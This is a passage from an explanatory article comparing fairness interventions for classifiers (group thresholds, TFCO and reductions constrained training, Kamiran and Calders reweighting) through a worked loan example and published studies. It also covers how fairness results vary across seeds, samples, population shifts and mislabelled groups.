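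Group labels may also be unreliable because they were deliberately altered to protect people's privacy, the case studied in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020). Applying the correction by Hardt and colleagues directly to these labels does not ensure equalised odds for the real groups. The paper's modified version does, by first estimating the real groups' error rates from the altered labels. This estimation works because the original model doesn't use the labels as an input.

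Xian and Zhao combine these ideas in a method called LinearPost, which handles known or unknown groups, overlapping groups and any number of classes. It picks the class y with the lowest value of

r(y) + q₁w₁(y) + … + q_K w_K(y)

Here r(y) is the estimated chance that y is the wrong class, q₁ to q_K are the person's chances of belonging to each of K groups, and the weights w raise or lower how readily each class is assigned to members of each group. A linear programme finds the weights. For equal opportunity, the "groups" are combinations such as repayers in B, so the method has to estimate q even when the applicant is known to belong to B. The fairness guarantee depends on these estimates being multicalibrated, and the accuracy guarantee depends on r being correct. The method does not cover equal precision.

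*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the theory to several attributes at once, such as race and sex. The best classifier again uses a threshold that varies from person to person. A developer can obtain it by post-processing or by training with error penalties that differ between people.

*Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that target only demographic parity and adjust predictions without recorded outcomes. One changes the predicted probabilities as little as possible while limiting their covariance with group membership. A lender using it can equalise the groups' average probabilities and still approve the groups at different rates. The other, optimal swapping, changes the yes-or-no decisions directly until the approval rates are close enough.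 Both can handle more than two classes, but the experiments mainly covered yes-or-no tasks. The methods adjust a whole batch of cases together, so they suit a yearly admissions round better than a lender that must answer each applicant on the day.

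## Which approach gives the lowest error at a given level of fairness?

Constrained training and group thresholds tie in the loan example because the lender's scores are as good as its data allow. Real scores are only roughly right, and experiments on tabular data (rows of recorded facts about people) mostly don't support many researchers' expectation that constrained training will do better on such scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the usual reason for that expectation, which is that such methods optimise accuracy and fairness at the same time. However, these experiments have tested methods related to TFCO far more often than TFCO itself.

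### Few studies have run TFCO itself

Maheshwari and Perrot used the library's own code to compare TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO) with the reductions method, simple reweighting by group size and several newer methods. Their data included census incomes, tweets, and celebrity photos described by 38 yes-or-no attributes. No method was best across all the datasets and fairness criteria. Their TFCO results cover only linear models, because they couldn't get the library to work reliably with more complex ones.

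They also didn't hold the level of fairness fixed. For each method, they found the highest validation accuracy and then chose the fairest model within 3 points of it. Under this rule, the invented lender could choose a model with an error rate of 25.0% but not one with 25.2%. The rule shows how fair each method can be when it gives up about 3 points of accuracy, which isn't quite the same as the lowest error for a given gap.

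Other papers use TFCO as the baseline for a new algorithm. *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (2021) does so on five tabular and two image datasets, and *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022) on tasks with several classes or groups. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019) uses the library to rank relevant items above irrelevant ones equally often across two groups. In one test, only TFCO brought the two groups' rates within 1 point of each other, which it did by raising one rate and lowering the other.

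Most other evidence about constrained training comes from the reductions method or from *FairGBM* (2022). FairGBM applies TFCO's proxy constraints to gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In FairGBM, the new trees must also reduce smooth proxies for the fairness violations.

Baseline names can be misleading, so a reader who wants to know how TFCO performs has to check what each study ran. In *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (2022), for example, the method called "Proxy-Lagrangian" smooths only the objective and leaves the constraints as counts, whereas TFCO gives the model player smooth versions of both.

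### A Lagrangian method, thresholds and reweighting side by side

Jiang and Nachum compared all three approaches on five datasets. Their own reweighting method adjusts the weights over 100 rounds of retraining, so it is more elaborate than the fixed Kamiran and Calders weights. The thresholds follow Hardt and colleagues. The Lagrangian method, from a 2017 paper by Eban and colleagues, uses the hinge loss for both players. Cotter and colleagues advise against this version, which is not TFCO's proxy-Lagrangian.

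The table gives test error and fairness violation, in points, for the ten comparisons that include all three.

| Dataset and criterion | No correction | Group thresholds | Hinge Lagrangian | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, demographic parity | 9.4%, 3.5 | 9.7%, 0.7 | 10.5%, 1.3 | 9.6%, 0.6 |
| Bank Marketing, equal opportunity | 9.4%, 14.5 | 9.6%, 5.1 | 9.9%, 12.4 | 9.5%, 4.3 |
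| COMPAS, demographic parity | 31.5%, 20.5 | 32.5%, 2.0 | 40.2%, 5.0 | 35.4%, 1.6 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 31.5%, 23.7 | 31.6%, 2.6 | 36.9%, 11.4 | 33.6%, 7.7 |
| Communities and Crime, demographic parity | 11.6%, 42.1 | 32.1%, 6.5 | 28.5%, 5.2 | 30.1%, 1.1 |
| Communities and Crime, equal opportunity | 11.6%, 55.1 | 17.6%, 5.8 | 28.5%, 9.0 | 26.9%, 8.3 |
| German Credit, demographic parity | 24.9%, 7.7 | 24.9%, 3.5 | 25.5%, 4.1 | 25.2%, 1.4 |
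| German Credit, equal opportunity | 24.9%, 11.2 | 24.5%, 9.2 | 27.3%, 7.6 | 25.5%, 6.6 |
| Adult, demographic parity | 14.2%, 11.7 | 16.6%, 1.3 | 20.5%, 2.0 | 16.5%, 0.4 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 14.2%, 12.0 | 14.4%, 1.7 | 19.7%, 3.7 | 14.5%, 0.9 |

Reweighting had the smallest fairness violation in eight of the ten rows, and thresholds had the lowest error in six. Reweighting was better than thresholds on both measures in four rows and worse on both in two. In the other four, each method was better on one measure. The Lagrangian method was worse than thresholds on both measures in eight rows.

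Jiang and Nachum also tested equalised odds, and demographic parity without the group as an input. They left thresholds out of these comparisons because equalised odds requires random decisions, and thresholds that depend on the group cannot be used when the group is not an input. Reweighting had the smallest violation in seven of these ten comparisons and the Lagrangian method in the other three.

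The poor results for the Lagrangian method are weak evidence about how well TFCO performs. When both players used the hinge, training often converged to useless solutions, so Jiang and Nachum loosened the limits in steps of 5% until this stopped. Cotter and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy on COMPAS and reduced it by using true counts for the multipliers.

The comparison has other weaknesses. All the methods except the Lagrangian one used the same standard logistic regression program, so part of the Lagrangian method's higher error may come from how its model was trained. Some differences are also tiny. Each error rate on German Credit corresponds to a whole number of people out of 330, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, thresholds and reweighting differ by one mistake under demographic parity and three under equal opportunity.

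Even the clean rows can be hard to interpret. On Adult, thresholds gave an error of 14.43% with a violation of 1.7 points, and reweighting gave 14.46% with 0.9 points. To tell which is better, we would need to know the error that thresholds give at 0.9 points.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that two mistakes had made post-processing look worse than it is. One is comparing methods at different tolerances. Researchers usually apply post-processing to equalise the rates between groups exactly, whereas most other methods leave some gap.

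In the loan example, the lender makes at least 53.7 expected errors per 200 applicants under exact equalised odds. If the lender allows gaps of up to 5 points in both TPR and FPR, the minimum falls to 49.3. It can reach this minimum by leaving its decisions about A unchanged and approving 89% of the people in B's 0.4 row, which gives gaps of 5 points in TPR and 4.5 in FPR. A study that compared exact post-processing with constrained training at a 5-point tolerance would therefore show an error rate 2.2 percentage points lower for constrained training, entirely because of the tolerance.

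Popular software made this mistake easy, because it offered a fast method for exact equality but none for approximate equality. Cruz and Hardt wrote a method for approximate equality and released it in the Python package error-parity. It assigns each group a point in the region under that group's ROC curve, and no two groups' points may differ by more than the tolerance in either true positive rate or false positive rate. It finds the points with the lowest overall error by solving a linear programme, which usually takes a few seconds.

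The other mistake is comparing methods that start from different models. Suppose a rival firm offers the lender a model trained with a fairness constraint. It has the same 1.3-point TPR gap as the lender's adjusted thresholds, but makes 46 errors instead of 50. The rival also bought an extra piece of data that identifies four of the five defaulters in A's top row. Any rule that refuses those four people makes four fewer errors, however it treats B, so the lower error count doesn't show that constrained training is better.

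Cruz and Hardt's remedy, "unprocessing", takes the scores of a constrained model and sets new group thresholds that minimise its errors with no fairness limit. For the rival's model, this raises B's threshold until the model again refuses the 30 people in the 0.4 row, which leaves 40 errors. The lender's own model makes 44 without a limit. The rival's model makes four fewer errors with or without the fairness limit, so its whole lead comes from better scores. Adjusting the thresholds on those scores to meet the fairness limit would also have given 46 errors.

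Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model, because if scores are calibrated in every group, the same threshold minimises errors for all of them.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 types of model. Four were ordinary: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these with one of five fairness methods:

- **Learned fair representations** re-encodes the inputs before training to hide the group.
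- **Correlation remover** also changes the inputs, by removing their correlation with the group.
- **Exponentiated gradient** is the reductions method in its usual form.
- **Grid search** is a simpler version of reductions that tries a fixed set of multipliers.
- **FairGBM** works only with gradient boosting.

They trained 50 models of each type with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 per scenario. Ten of the 11 scenarios came from five prediction tasks in US census survey data, each run once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. The eleventh used a survey of medical spending with 49,075 rows and three groups. The fairness criterion was equalised odds in every scenario.

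Each time, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the one with the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness. They then adjusted that model's thresholds for every tolerance from zero upwards in steps of 1 point, and compared the trade-off curve with all 1,000 original models on test data.

In all 11 scenarios, the curve from this one model matched or beat every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the fairness methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM did best. Both methods that change the inputs had poor trade-offs, and learned fair representations achieved high fairness only by losing a lot of accuracy.

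Part of this result is close to guaranteed. If a constrained model makes its decisions by applying thresholds to a score, post-processing can choose those same thresholds. On the data used to fit the thresholds, post-processing that model at its own level of unfairness therefore can't give a higher error than the model itself. The part that needed testing was whether the model that is most accurate without a limit on unfairness is also the most accurate under every limit.

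The savings example from Woodworth and colleagues shows that the more accurate of two models can become by far the worse one under equalised odds. Cruz and Hardt found nothing like this among their 11,000 models. When they compared pairs of models, the one with the higher accuracy before post-processing stayed more accurate at every fairness tolerance.

The table shows which model won on each of the census tasks with four groups.

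| Task | Rows | Most accurate model after unprocessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting | 82.1% |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting | 80.8% |
| Travel time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting with correlation remover | 71.3% |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with grid search | 77.0% |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting with correlation remover | 83.1% |

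On three of the five tasks, the best model was trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed. This complicates the advice to train an ordinary model and adjust its thresholds. Cruz and Hardt suggest that a fairness method can sometimes produce better scores, perhaps because some of these methods use much more computing time. The result could also be due to chance, because five of the six types of boosted model involved a fairness method. If all six produced equally good scores, one of those five would usually be best.

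### What a whole trade-off curve costs

A lender that doesn't know its limit in advance may want to see the error at several levels of fairness before choosing. If it adjusts thresholds, it trains one model and then solves a small problem for each level. Cruz and Hardt found that this added little to the training time. FairGBM also added relatively little, but both versions of the reductions method took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

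With the reductions method, each point on the curve also needs a new run. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used the method as a baseline and trained 1,188 configurations to cover 12 tasks, three fairness criteria, a range of tolerances and three random seeds. The paper's approach is a network pretrained for fairness that handles every task and criterion without retraining.

A constrained model may also miss the level of fairness the developer asked for. In Cruz and Hardt's census income task, models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM varied widely in how well they met the constraint, and adjusting thresholds controlled the fairness gap more precisely. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) reports that explicit constraints consistently met their targets on the Law and Adult datasets with little loss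 of accuracy, while penalties gave unpredictable results and reduced accuracy more. These findings are compatible because a constraint can be easier to control than a penalty but harder to control than a threshold.

### How far the result reaches

Cruz and Hardt didn't test TFCO or the Kamiran and Calders weights. FairGBM is the closest substitute for TFCO, and its results suggest that proxy constraints work well with boosted trees but gain nothing over adjusting thresholds. The study offers only indirect evidence about reweighting, because both preprocessing methods it tested change the inputs rather than weight the examples. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) introduces a benchmark for preprocessing methods, but it compares them with uncorrected data, not with constraints or group thresholds.

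Some of the 11 scenarios were also easy. With two racial groups, the most accurate model had a violation below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two. A tie between methods means little when there is almost nothing to correct. The income task is a much better test because the violation there was 38 points with four groups and 16 with two.

Theory favours thresholds when the scores are close to the best possible, as they probably were on the census datasets, because those are very large. On the much smaller medical survey, post-processing still matched or beat the other methods, but the confidence intervals were wide, and Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores from smaller datasets may be further from the best possible. A lender with a few thousand past loans has a dataset closer in size to the medical survey than to the census datasets.

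The census study deliberately leaves out COMPAS and German Credit, which supply four of the ten rows in Jiang and Nachum's table. Other researchers have found measurement bias in COMPAS and inputs that reveal the outcome. German Credit has only 1,000 rows from the 1970s, and coding errors make it impossible to recover a person's sex. These flaws are good reasons to trust the census results more, but leaving out both datasets means that the two studies hardly overlap.

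As a further check, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried 10,000 pairs of group thresholds on the scores of an ordinary logistic regression for the Adult data. It compared the best pairs with an algorithm that optimises accuracy and fairness together during training. The thresholds gave a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. The paper selected the best pairs on the same test data it used to report results, which favours thresholds slightly, although fitting two numbers to 40,222 people leaves little room for overfitting.

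Constrained training tends to beat methods that change the data. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026), the reductions method and another method that acts during training had better trade-off curves than the paper's own technique for altering the data. The paper describes this as expected, because such methods work directly on the decision boundary. It argues that changing the data has a practical advantage, because an organisation can correct a dataset once before releasing it to others. The result is consistent with the usual view of data correction, but it doesn't show how constrained training compares with adjusting thresholds.

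### Images and text

Cruz and Hardt leave images and text to future work. There is less evidence on these, and it is less favourable to TFCO's approach. Jung and colleagues compared their FairDRO method with nine others that act during training, including the proxy-Lagrangian and the Kamiran and Calders weights. They used logistic regression on Adult and COMPAS, an image network on face photos, and the language model BERT on online comments that mention an ethnic group.

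FairDRO had the best trade-off on Adult, COMPAS and the comments. When sorting the face photos into three age ranges, the proxy-Lagrangian was much less accurate than the other methods. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding a stable solution to the game. They also report that Lagrangian methods failed to meet the constraints in complex image and language tasks. They ran their experiments in PyTorch, so they presumably wrote their own version of the method instead of using TFCO.

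They also object on theoretical grounds that replacing two rates with smooth upper bounds doesn't give an upper bound on the difference between them, which is what fairness constraints usually limit. That is true of a plain difference, but TFCO avoids the problem by rewriting the subtracted rate as a rate of refusals.

Maheshwari and Perrot's trouble with non-linear models makes the practical complaint more credible, since two independent teams had difficulty getting such methods to work on networks. However, *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization* reports training six-layer image networks with TFCO, and Cotter and colleagues reported usable results for small networks. A developer using TFCO on a large network should probably allow extra time for tuning.

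*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a final layer that replaces the network's unrestricted predictions for a batch of people with the closest set of predictions that satisfies the fairness limit. Because the layer has a usable gradient, the rest of the network can learn to work with the correction. This method was more accurate than every alternative in the comparison, typically by 2–5% relative to a projection method and by more relative to Lagrangian training. Training with fairness in mind may therefore help, even if Lagrange multipliers aren't the best way to do it.

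None of these studies settles whether group thresholds would do just as well on images and text. Jung and colleagues included no post-processing.

### Why the rankings disagree

Studies often measure accuracy differently. Jung and colleagues averaged accuracy over every combination of group and class, giving small combinations the same weight as large ones. In the loan example, this averaging reverses the ranking of the three rules.

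| Rule | TPR gap | Total error | Average accuracy over the four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 33.7 points | 22% | 74.5% |
| Lower threshold for B | 1.3 points | 25% | 75.4% |
| Kamiran and Calders weights | 17.8 points in B's favour | 27% | 76.1% |

The weighted model is the worst by total error and the best by balanced accuracy. The weights give each of the four combinations the same total influence, so training maximises the average accuracy across them, which is balanced accuracy. Reweighting will therefore seem to lose less accuracy in a study that reports balanced accuracy than in one that reports total error.

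*Task-tailored Pre-processing* measures performance by AUC, which depends on how well a score ranks people. Moving a threshold leaves the ranking unchanged, so AUC can't measure how much error group-specific thresholds add.

Access to group membership matters just as much, and at a 5-point limit the invented lender makes about five fewer errors with it. Group thresholds use group membership for every decision, whereas a model trained with TFCO or the reductions method can learn from group labels and then make decisions without them. The fair comparison for such a model is with a group-blind correction like Menon and Williamson's. A lender that cannot use group membership can't rely on Cruz and Hardt's result to choose between these two approaches.

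Tuning is harder to equalise across methods. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 random settings for every type of model, while Jiang and Nachum fixed the settings in advance for all methods. Maheshwari and Perrot tried 90 combinations of settings for one baseline, 72 for another and 6 for their own method. They kept the default settings for TFCO because these had worked best in their first trials. The Kamiran and Calders weights have nothing to tune, so they appear as a single point on a plot where other methods have a curve. Readers can then easily find a rival setting that looks better, even if few developers would have picked it in advance.

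Finally, all these rankings measure error against recorded outcomes, which can be wrong. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in a group would repay, but the records wrongly list 10 of them, chosen at random, as defaulters. A perfect rule approves all 40, and 10 of those approvals count as errors. Its recorded TPR is 30 out of 30, the same 100% as in a second group with accurate records, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But its recorded FPR is 10 out of 70, or 14%, compared with zero in the second group, so it fails equalised odds.

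*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a more general version of this. When the bias consists of such mislabelling, training under equal opportunity or with suitable reweighting can recover the best classifier for the true outcomes. Equalised odds and demographic parity are inadequate in that case. In Jiang and Nachum's test with deliberately corrupted digit labels, post-processing reached only 89.8% accuracy on the true labels, well below both the Lagrangian method and reweighting. It could only relabel the least certain predictions of "2", whereas the other methods changed what the network learned.

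## Do the results survive a new seed, sample or population?

Suppose the lender has lowered group B's threshold and reduced its TPR gap to 1.3 points. Next year it retrains the model on a new set of past borrowers, with a different random seed. The people who apply may differ from last year's, and the lender's records may put some of them in the wrong group. Any of these can widen the gap again, and they affect constrained training, reweighting and thresholds in different ways.

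### A different sample

Under the lender's original rule, B's TPR of 56.8% is estimated from only 37 repayers. Its standard error is √(0.568 × 0.432/37), or 8.1 points, which is more than the 5-point limit. A's TPR has a standard error of 3.7 points. The measured gap of 33.7 points has a standard error of 8.9 points and a 95% interval from about 16 to 51. The lender can be confident that there is a gap, but its size is very uncertain.

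The sample also affects which rule the lender gets. Suppose the scores stay accurate and the lender recalculates the Kamiran and Calders weights for each new sample. With a model that sees the group, these weights change decisions only if the groups' repayment rates in the sample differ by more than about 20 points. The true difference is 26 points, and the sample difference has a standard error of 6.8. In about one sample in five, the weights would change no decisions and the 33.7-point gap would remain. In nearly all the others, they would produce the 17.8-point gap in B's favour.

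With constrained training and group thresholds, the lender chooses a rule by its measured gap. If a rule's true gap is 1.3 points, B would appear more than 5 points behind in about 28% of samples and more than 5 points ahead in another 16%. The lender might then correct for a large gap that doesn't exist.

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran four fairness methods on ten random splits of five real datasets and found surprisingly large differences in fairness between splits. The method most like TFCO was the constrained classifier by Zafar and colleagues. On the Adult data, it gave perhaps the best balance between accuracy and equal approval rates for men and women, but the ratio of those rates varied a lot between splits. The ratio varied much more when the method corrected for race and sex together,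 probably because the combined groups are smaller. The study didn't include the Kamiran and Calders weights or group thresholds, so it can't show whether those are more stable.

In a later and much larger benchmark, *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in models with no fairness correction. They ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, mainly to compare methods that act during training. The table shows means and standard deviations for the uncorrected models over ten trials with different splits and seeds.

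| Dataset and groups | People | Accuracy | TPR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 1,000 | 75.2% ± 2.2 | 8.3 ± 6.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 67.1% ± 1.1 | 20.1 ± 4.0 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 41,188 | 91.2% ± 0.6 | 6.2 ± 4.9 |
| Adult, gender | 45,222 | 85.4% ± 0.3 | 7.9 ± 2.9 |
| Census income, race | 195,665 | 82.4% ± 0.1 | 6.2 ± 0.5 |

The gap between groups varies far more from split to split than accuracy does, and a large dataset doesn't always prevent this. In Bank Marketing, the larger group outnumbers the smaller by 38 to 1 and only about 12% of outcomes are positive, so the smaller group may have little more than 100 positive cases. Halving the gap on one split of these data is therefore very weak evidence that a method works.

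Averaging over ten splits gives a better estimate of how a method usually performs. But a lender deploys one model, and its fairness gap can easily be a standard deviation or more from the average. Random splits of one dataset also contain mostly the same people, so they may understate how much results would vary between separately collected samples.

### Small groups in clinical data

Medical studies often involve very small groups. Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, studied classifiers that detect mental health conditions from recorded video interviews. They used Fairlearn to set separate thresholds by gender, race, education or age. This brought the groups' TPRs and FPRs closer together but lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, by 0.06 on average. In preliminary tests, the reductions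 method was less effective.

The study had only 73 participants, 22 of them without a mental health condition. In five-fold cross-validation, each test fold contained four or five people without a condition, so each group's FPR was based on only a few of them. Jiang and colleagues repeated the cross-validation 100 times and found the improvement highly significant. Repetition makes the average over splits more precise but adds no new people, so it's still unclear how well the thresholds would work for another 73 participants.

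Reweighting can make a small group's results worse on the measure it is meant to improve. In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 14,263 orthopaedic patients at a Florida hospital would have moderate or severe pain the day after surgery. Only 229 of the 14,263 did not speak English. The table compares their rates with those of English speakers as ratios. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and the researchers accepted ratios from 0.8 to 1.25.

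| Non-English speakers relative to English speakers | Before reweighting | After reweighting by language |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| FPR | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 1.30 |

Reweighting created a large disparity where the original model had been within the accepted range. The new disparity favoured non-English speakers, whose severe pain the model now detected more often and with fewer false alarms. A TPR can't exceed 100%, so a TPR ratio of 1.35 means the TPR for English speakers fell from 82% to 74% or less.

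Chance is unlikely to explain such a large change, because a TPR based on the 120 non-English speakers with high pain has a standard error of only about 4 points. The standard Kamiran and Calders weights are also an unlikely cause. Calculated from the patient counts, they would be 0.82 and 1.16 for non-English speakers and almost exactly 1 for everyone else, which should barely change the model. Davoudi and colleagues say they based their weights on the number of patients in each group, so they may have used a much stronger scheme. I would treat this case as a reason to check the results after reweighting, not as evidence of what the usual weights do.

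The study also found that reweighting by neighbourhood deprivation reduced bias between richer and poorer areas but increased it between white and non-white patients.

### A different seed

Training a neural network involves chance even when the data stay the same. The network starts with random parameters, and training usually shuffles the examples before each pass. An ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, reaches essentially the same solution from any starting point if training runs to completion.

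Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network to predict income from US census data, keeping the train-test split fixed. To separate the effects of two sources of chance, they changed only the starting parameters in one set of 50 runs and only the data order in another. They measured unfairness as the average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap between men and women.

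Most of the variation in unfairness between seeds came from the order of the data. When runs shared a data order, their unfairness rose and fell together from one pass through the data to the next, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 when they shared starting parameters but not the order. An employment task and smile detection on CelebA photos gave similar results.

The order of the batches matters because the latest ones have the strongest influence on fairness. Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 saved models from different runs on the same sequence of batches. Within one pass, the models reached similar levels of fairness, whatever their earlier training. The effect is strongest for small groups. High-earning women, the rarest combination of group and outcome, were nearly twice as likely as people in any other combination to have their predictions change in later training.

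This variation persisted under two common fairness methods, the Kamiran and Calders weights and a penalty for violating equalised odds. Ganesh and colleagues then rearranged the data for one extra pass so that the final batches had equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This made an uncorrected network about as fair as the networks trained with those methods. Ending the pass with three low-earning women for every high-earning one made the network much less fair, with little change in overall performance, and the weights and the penalty only partly protected against this. Someone could therefore make a model unfair by reordering its training data, without altering any of the examples.

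These experiments did not include TFCO. Its multipliers change with constraint violations during training, which may correct some of the drift, but the last model still depends heavily on the last few batches. That is another reason to choose among saved models or mix several of them. Thresholds fitted after training can correct the gap a particular seed produces, but the lender must refit them whenever it retrains.

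A developer can estimate how much unfairness varies between training runs from a single run. In the census experiment, unfairness varied across 200 passes of one run in almost the same way as across 200 separate runs. But picking the fairest of those 200 models and reporting its fairness gap on the data used to choose it would make the method look better than it is. Han and colleagues also saw fairness fluctuate much more than accuracy during training on tabular and image data. They got stable results by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a very low level before stopping.

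Variation between seeds can be large enough to hide the benefit of a fairness method. Ganesh and colleagues cite a study by Amir and colleagues that retested such methods on clinical texts and found no statistically significant improvement after accounting for this variation.

### Three approaches over ten seeds

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches over ten runs with different seeds, using records of 366,825 US outpatient treatment episodes for opioid addiction from 2015 to 2019. One task was to predict who would drop out of treatment early. Without correction, the share of patients wrongly flagged among those who did not drop out (the FPR) was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

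The table gives the lower group FPR divided by the higher one, with the standard deviation over the ten runs in brackets. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Constrained training here means the reductions method.

| Method | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.54 (0.005) | 0.53 (0.012) | 0.53 (0.012) | 0.50 (0.070) |
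| Reweighting | 0.97 (0.015) | 0.88 (0.010) | 0.91 (0.018) | 0.89 (0.054) |
| Constrained training | 0.98 (0.015) | 0.91 (0.072) | 0.92 (0.052) | Not tested |
| Group thresholds | 0.99 (0.006) | 0.93 (0.013) | 0.96 (0.015) | 0.70 (0.037) |

Without correction, the neural network's results varied about 13 times as much as logistic regression's. Each test set contained about 110,000 episodes, so sampling noise can explain only a small part of that. On the two tree-based models, constrained training was about as fair on average as reweighting, but much less consistent from run to run. Group thresholds were the fairest on average for every model except the neural network.

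Thresholds left an FPR gap of 19.9 points on the network, compared with 4.3 for reweighting. They also failed on the second task, predicting who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days, where the gap between age groups was still 37.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for thresholds to have much effect. That explanation seems incomplete, because a threshold can separate 0.98 from 0.99 as well as 0.48 from 0.49. Rounded scores, or a search that tried too few thresholds, could cause this. The result is a good reason to check thresholds on a network before using them, but it doesn't show that they generally fail on networks.

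### A changed population

A fairness correction can stop working even if the model and the meaning of its scores stay the same. Suppose that next year half as many applicants from group B fall in each of the top two score rows, and 15 more fall in the bottom row. Each score still corresponds to the same chance of repayment, and group A's applicants don't change.

| Rule | TPR gap, original applicants | TPR gap, new applicants |
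|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 33.7 points | 53.0 points |
| Lower threshold for B | 1.3 points | 10.1 points |
| Kamiran and Calders weights | 17.8 points in B's favour | 8.9 points in B's favour |

The second row also describes the best single model from constrained training, which makes the same decisions. Those decisions now break the 5-point limit because more of B's repayers are in the bottom row, where the lender refuses everyone. The weighted model looks better than before only because it had overcorrected.

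Thresholds are the easiest to fix. The lender could get back within 5 points by refusing about 27% of the applicants in A's 0.6 row, which would add roughly one expected error. With constrained training or reweighting, it would have to train a new model.

The lender has to notice the problem before it can make any of these repairs. It can see at once that B's approval rate has fallen from 60% to 45%. The TPR is much harder to track because it depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender never finds out.

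A rule can also stay within its limit while getting much worse in other ways. Suppose instead that a recession halves the repayment rate in B's 0.4 row, from 40% to 20%. With the lower threshold for B, the TPR gap is only 3.4 points, but 24 of the 30 loans to applicants in that row now default.

There is less real-world evidence on how corrections transfer. Wang and colleagues repeated their opioid analysis on records from 2020 to 2023, after the pandemic had changed how clinics provided treatment. New models trained on these records showed similar fairness patterns and predicted slightly better than the earlier ones. The disparities therefore persisted, but the analysis didn't test whether a correction fitted to patients from 2015 to 2019 would have worked for those treated in 2020.

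### Wrong or missing group labels

All three approaches need each person's group label, at least during training. Suppose the lender's records assign a random 20% of each group to the other group.

| Rule | TPR gap between recorded groups | TPR gap between true groups |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 19.3 points | 33.7 points |
| Lower threshold for recorded members of B | 5.3 points in B's favour | 9.0 points in A's favour |
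| Kamiran and Calders weights | 19.3 points | 33.7 points |

Mixing the groups makes them look more alike, so the lender underestimates the original gap. The errors affect both the choice of group thresholds and their use. One in five members of B gets the stricter threshold meant for A. The records suggest that the lender has slightly overcorrected in B's favour, but B is actually still 9 points behind. If the lender relied on the records to adjust the thresholds again, it would widen the true gap.

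The weights have no effect because the recorded groups' repayment rates differ by only 15.6 points, too little to change any decisions.

Constrained training can avoid using a wrong group label when making decisions if the model doesn't take the group as an input, but it still has to measure the gap between the recorded groups during training. In this example, the recorded gap for any model that doesn't use the group is 57% of the true gap, so a model exactly at the 5-point limit would have a true gap of 8.7 points.

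*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) derives an upper limit on how much a model can violate a constraint for the true groups when it satisfies that constraint for the recorded ones. It also presents two training methods that guarantee the constraints hold for the true groups. Both use robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst case within an assumed range of errors. In two case studies, these methods protected the true groups better than ordinary constraints on the recorded labels did.

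Such protection generally reduces accuracy somewhat, because it requires a stricter constraint. To keep the true gap below 5 points with a group-blind model, the lender would have to limit the recorded gap to 2.9 points. The lender also needs a reasonable estimate of how many labels are wrong, because the guarantee fails if it assumes too few errors, and it gives up accuracy for no benefit if it assumes too many.

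Missing labels can leave a group out of the analysis. The mental health study excluded its two Hispanic participants from the comparisons by race and its two non-binary participants from those by gender. The opioid study compared only Black and white patients because most of the other racial categories were small. Neither study can show whether its corrections helped or harmed the people it left out.

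Sometimes the recorded category is unsuitable. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) wanted to detect stigmatising language in hospital notes about transgender, non-binary and other gender-expansive patients. The gender field in medical records often contains the sex assigned at birth, so they searched the notes for terms such as "transgender" and checked the results by hand. This method misses patients whose notes never mention their gender identity.

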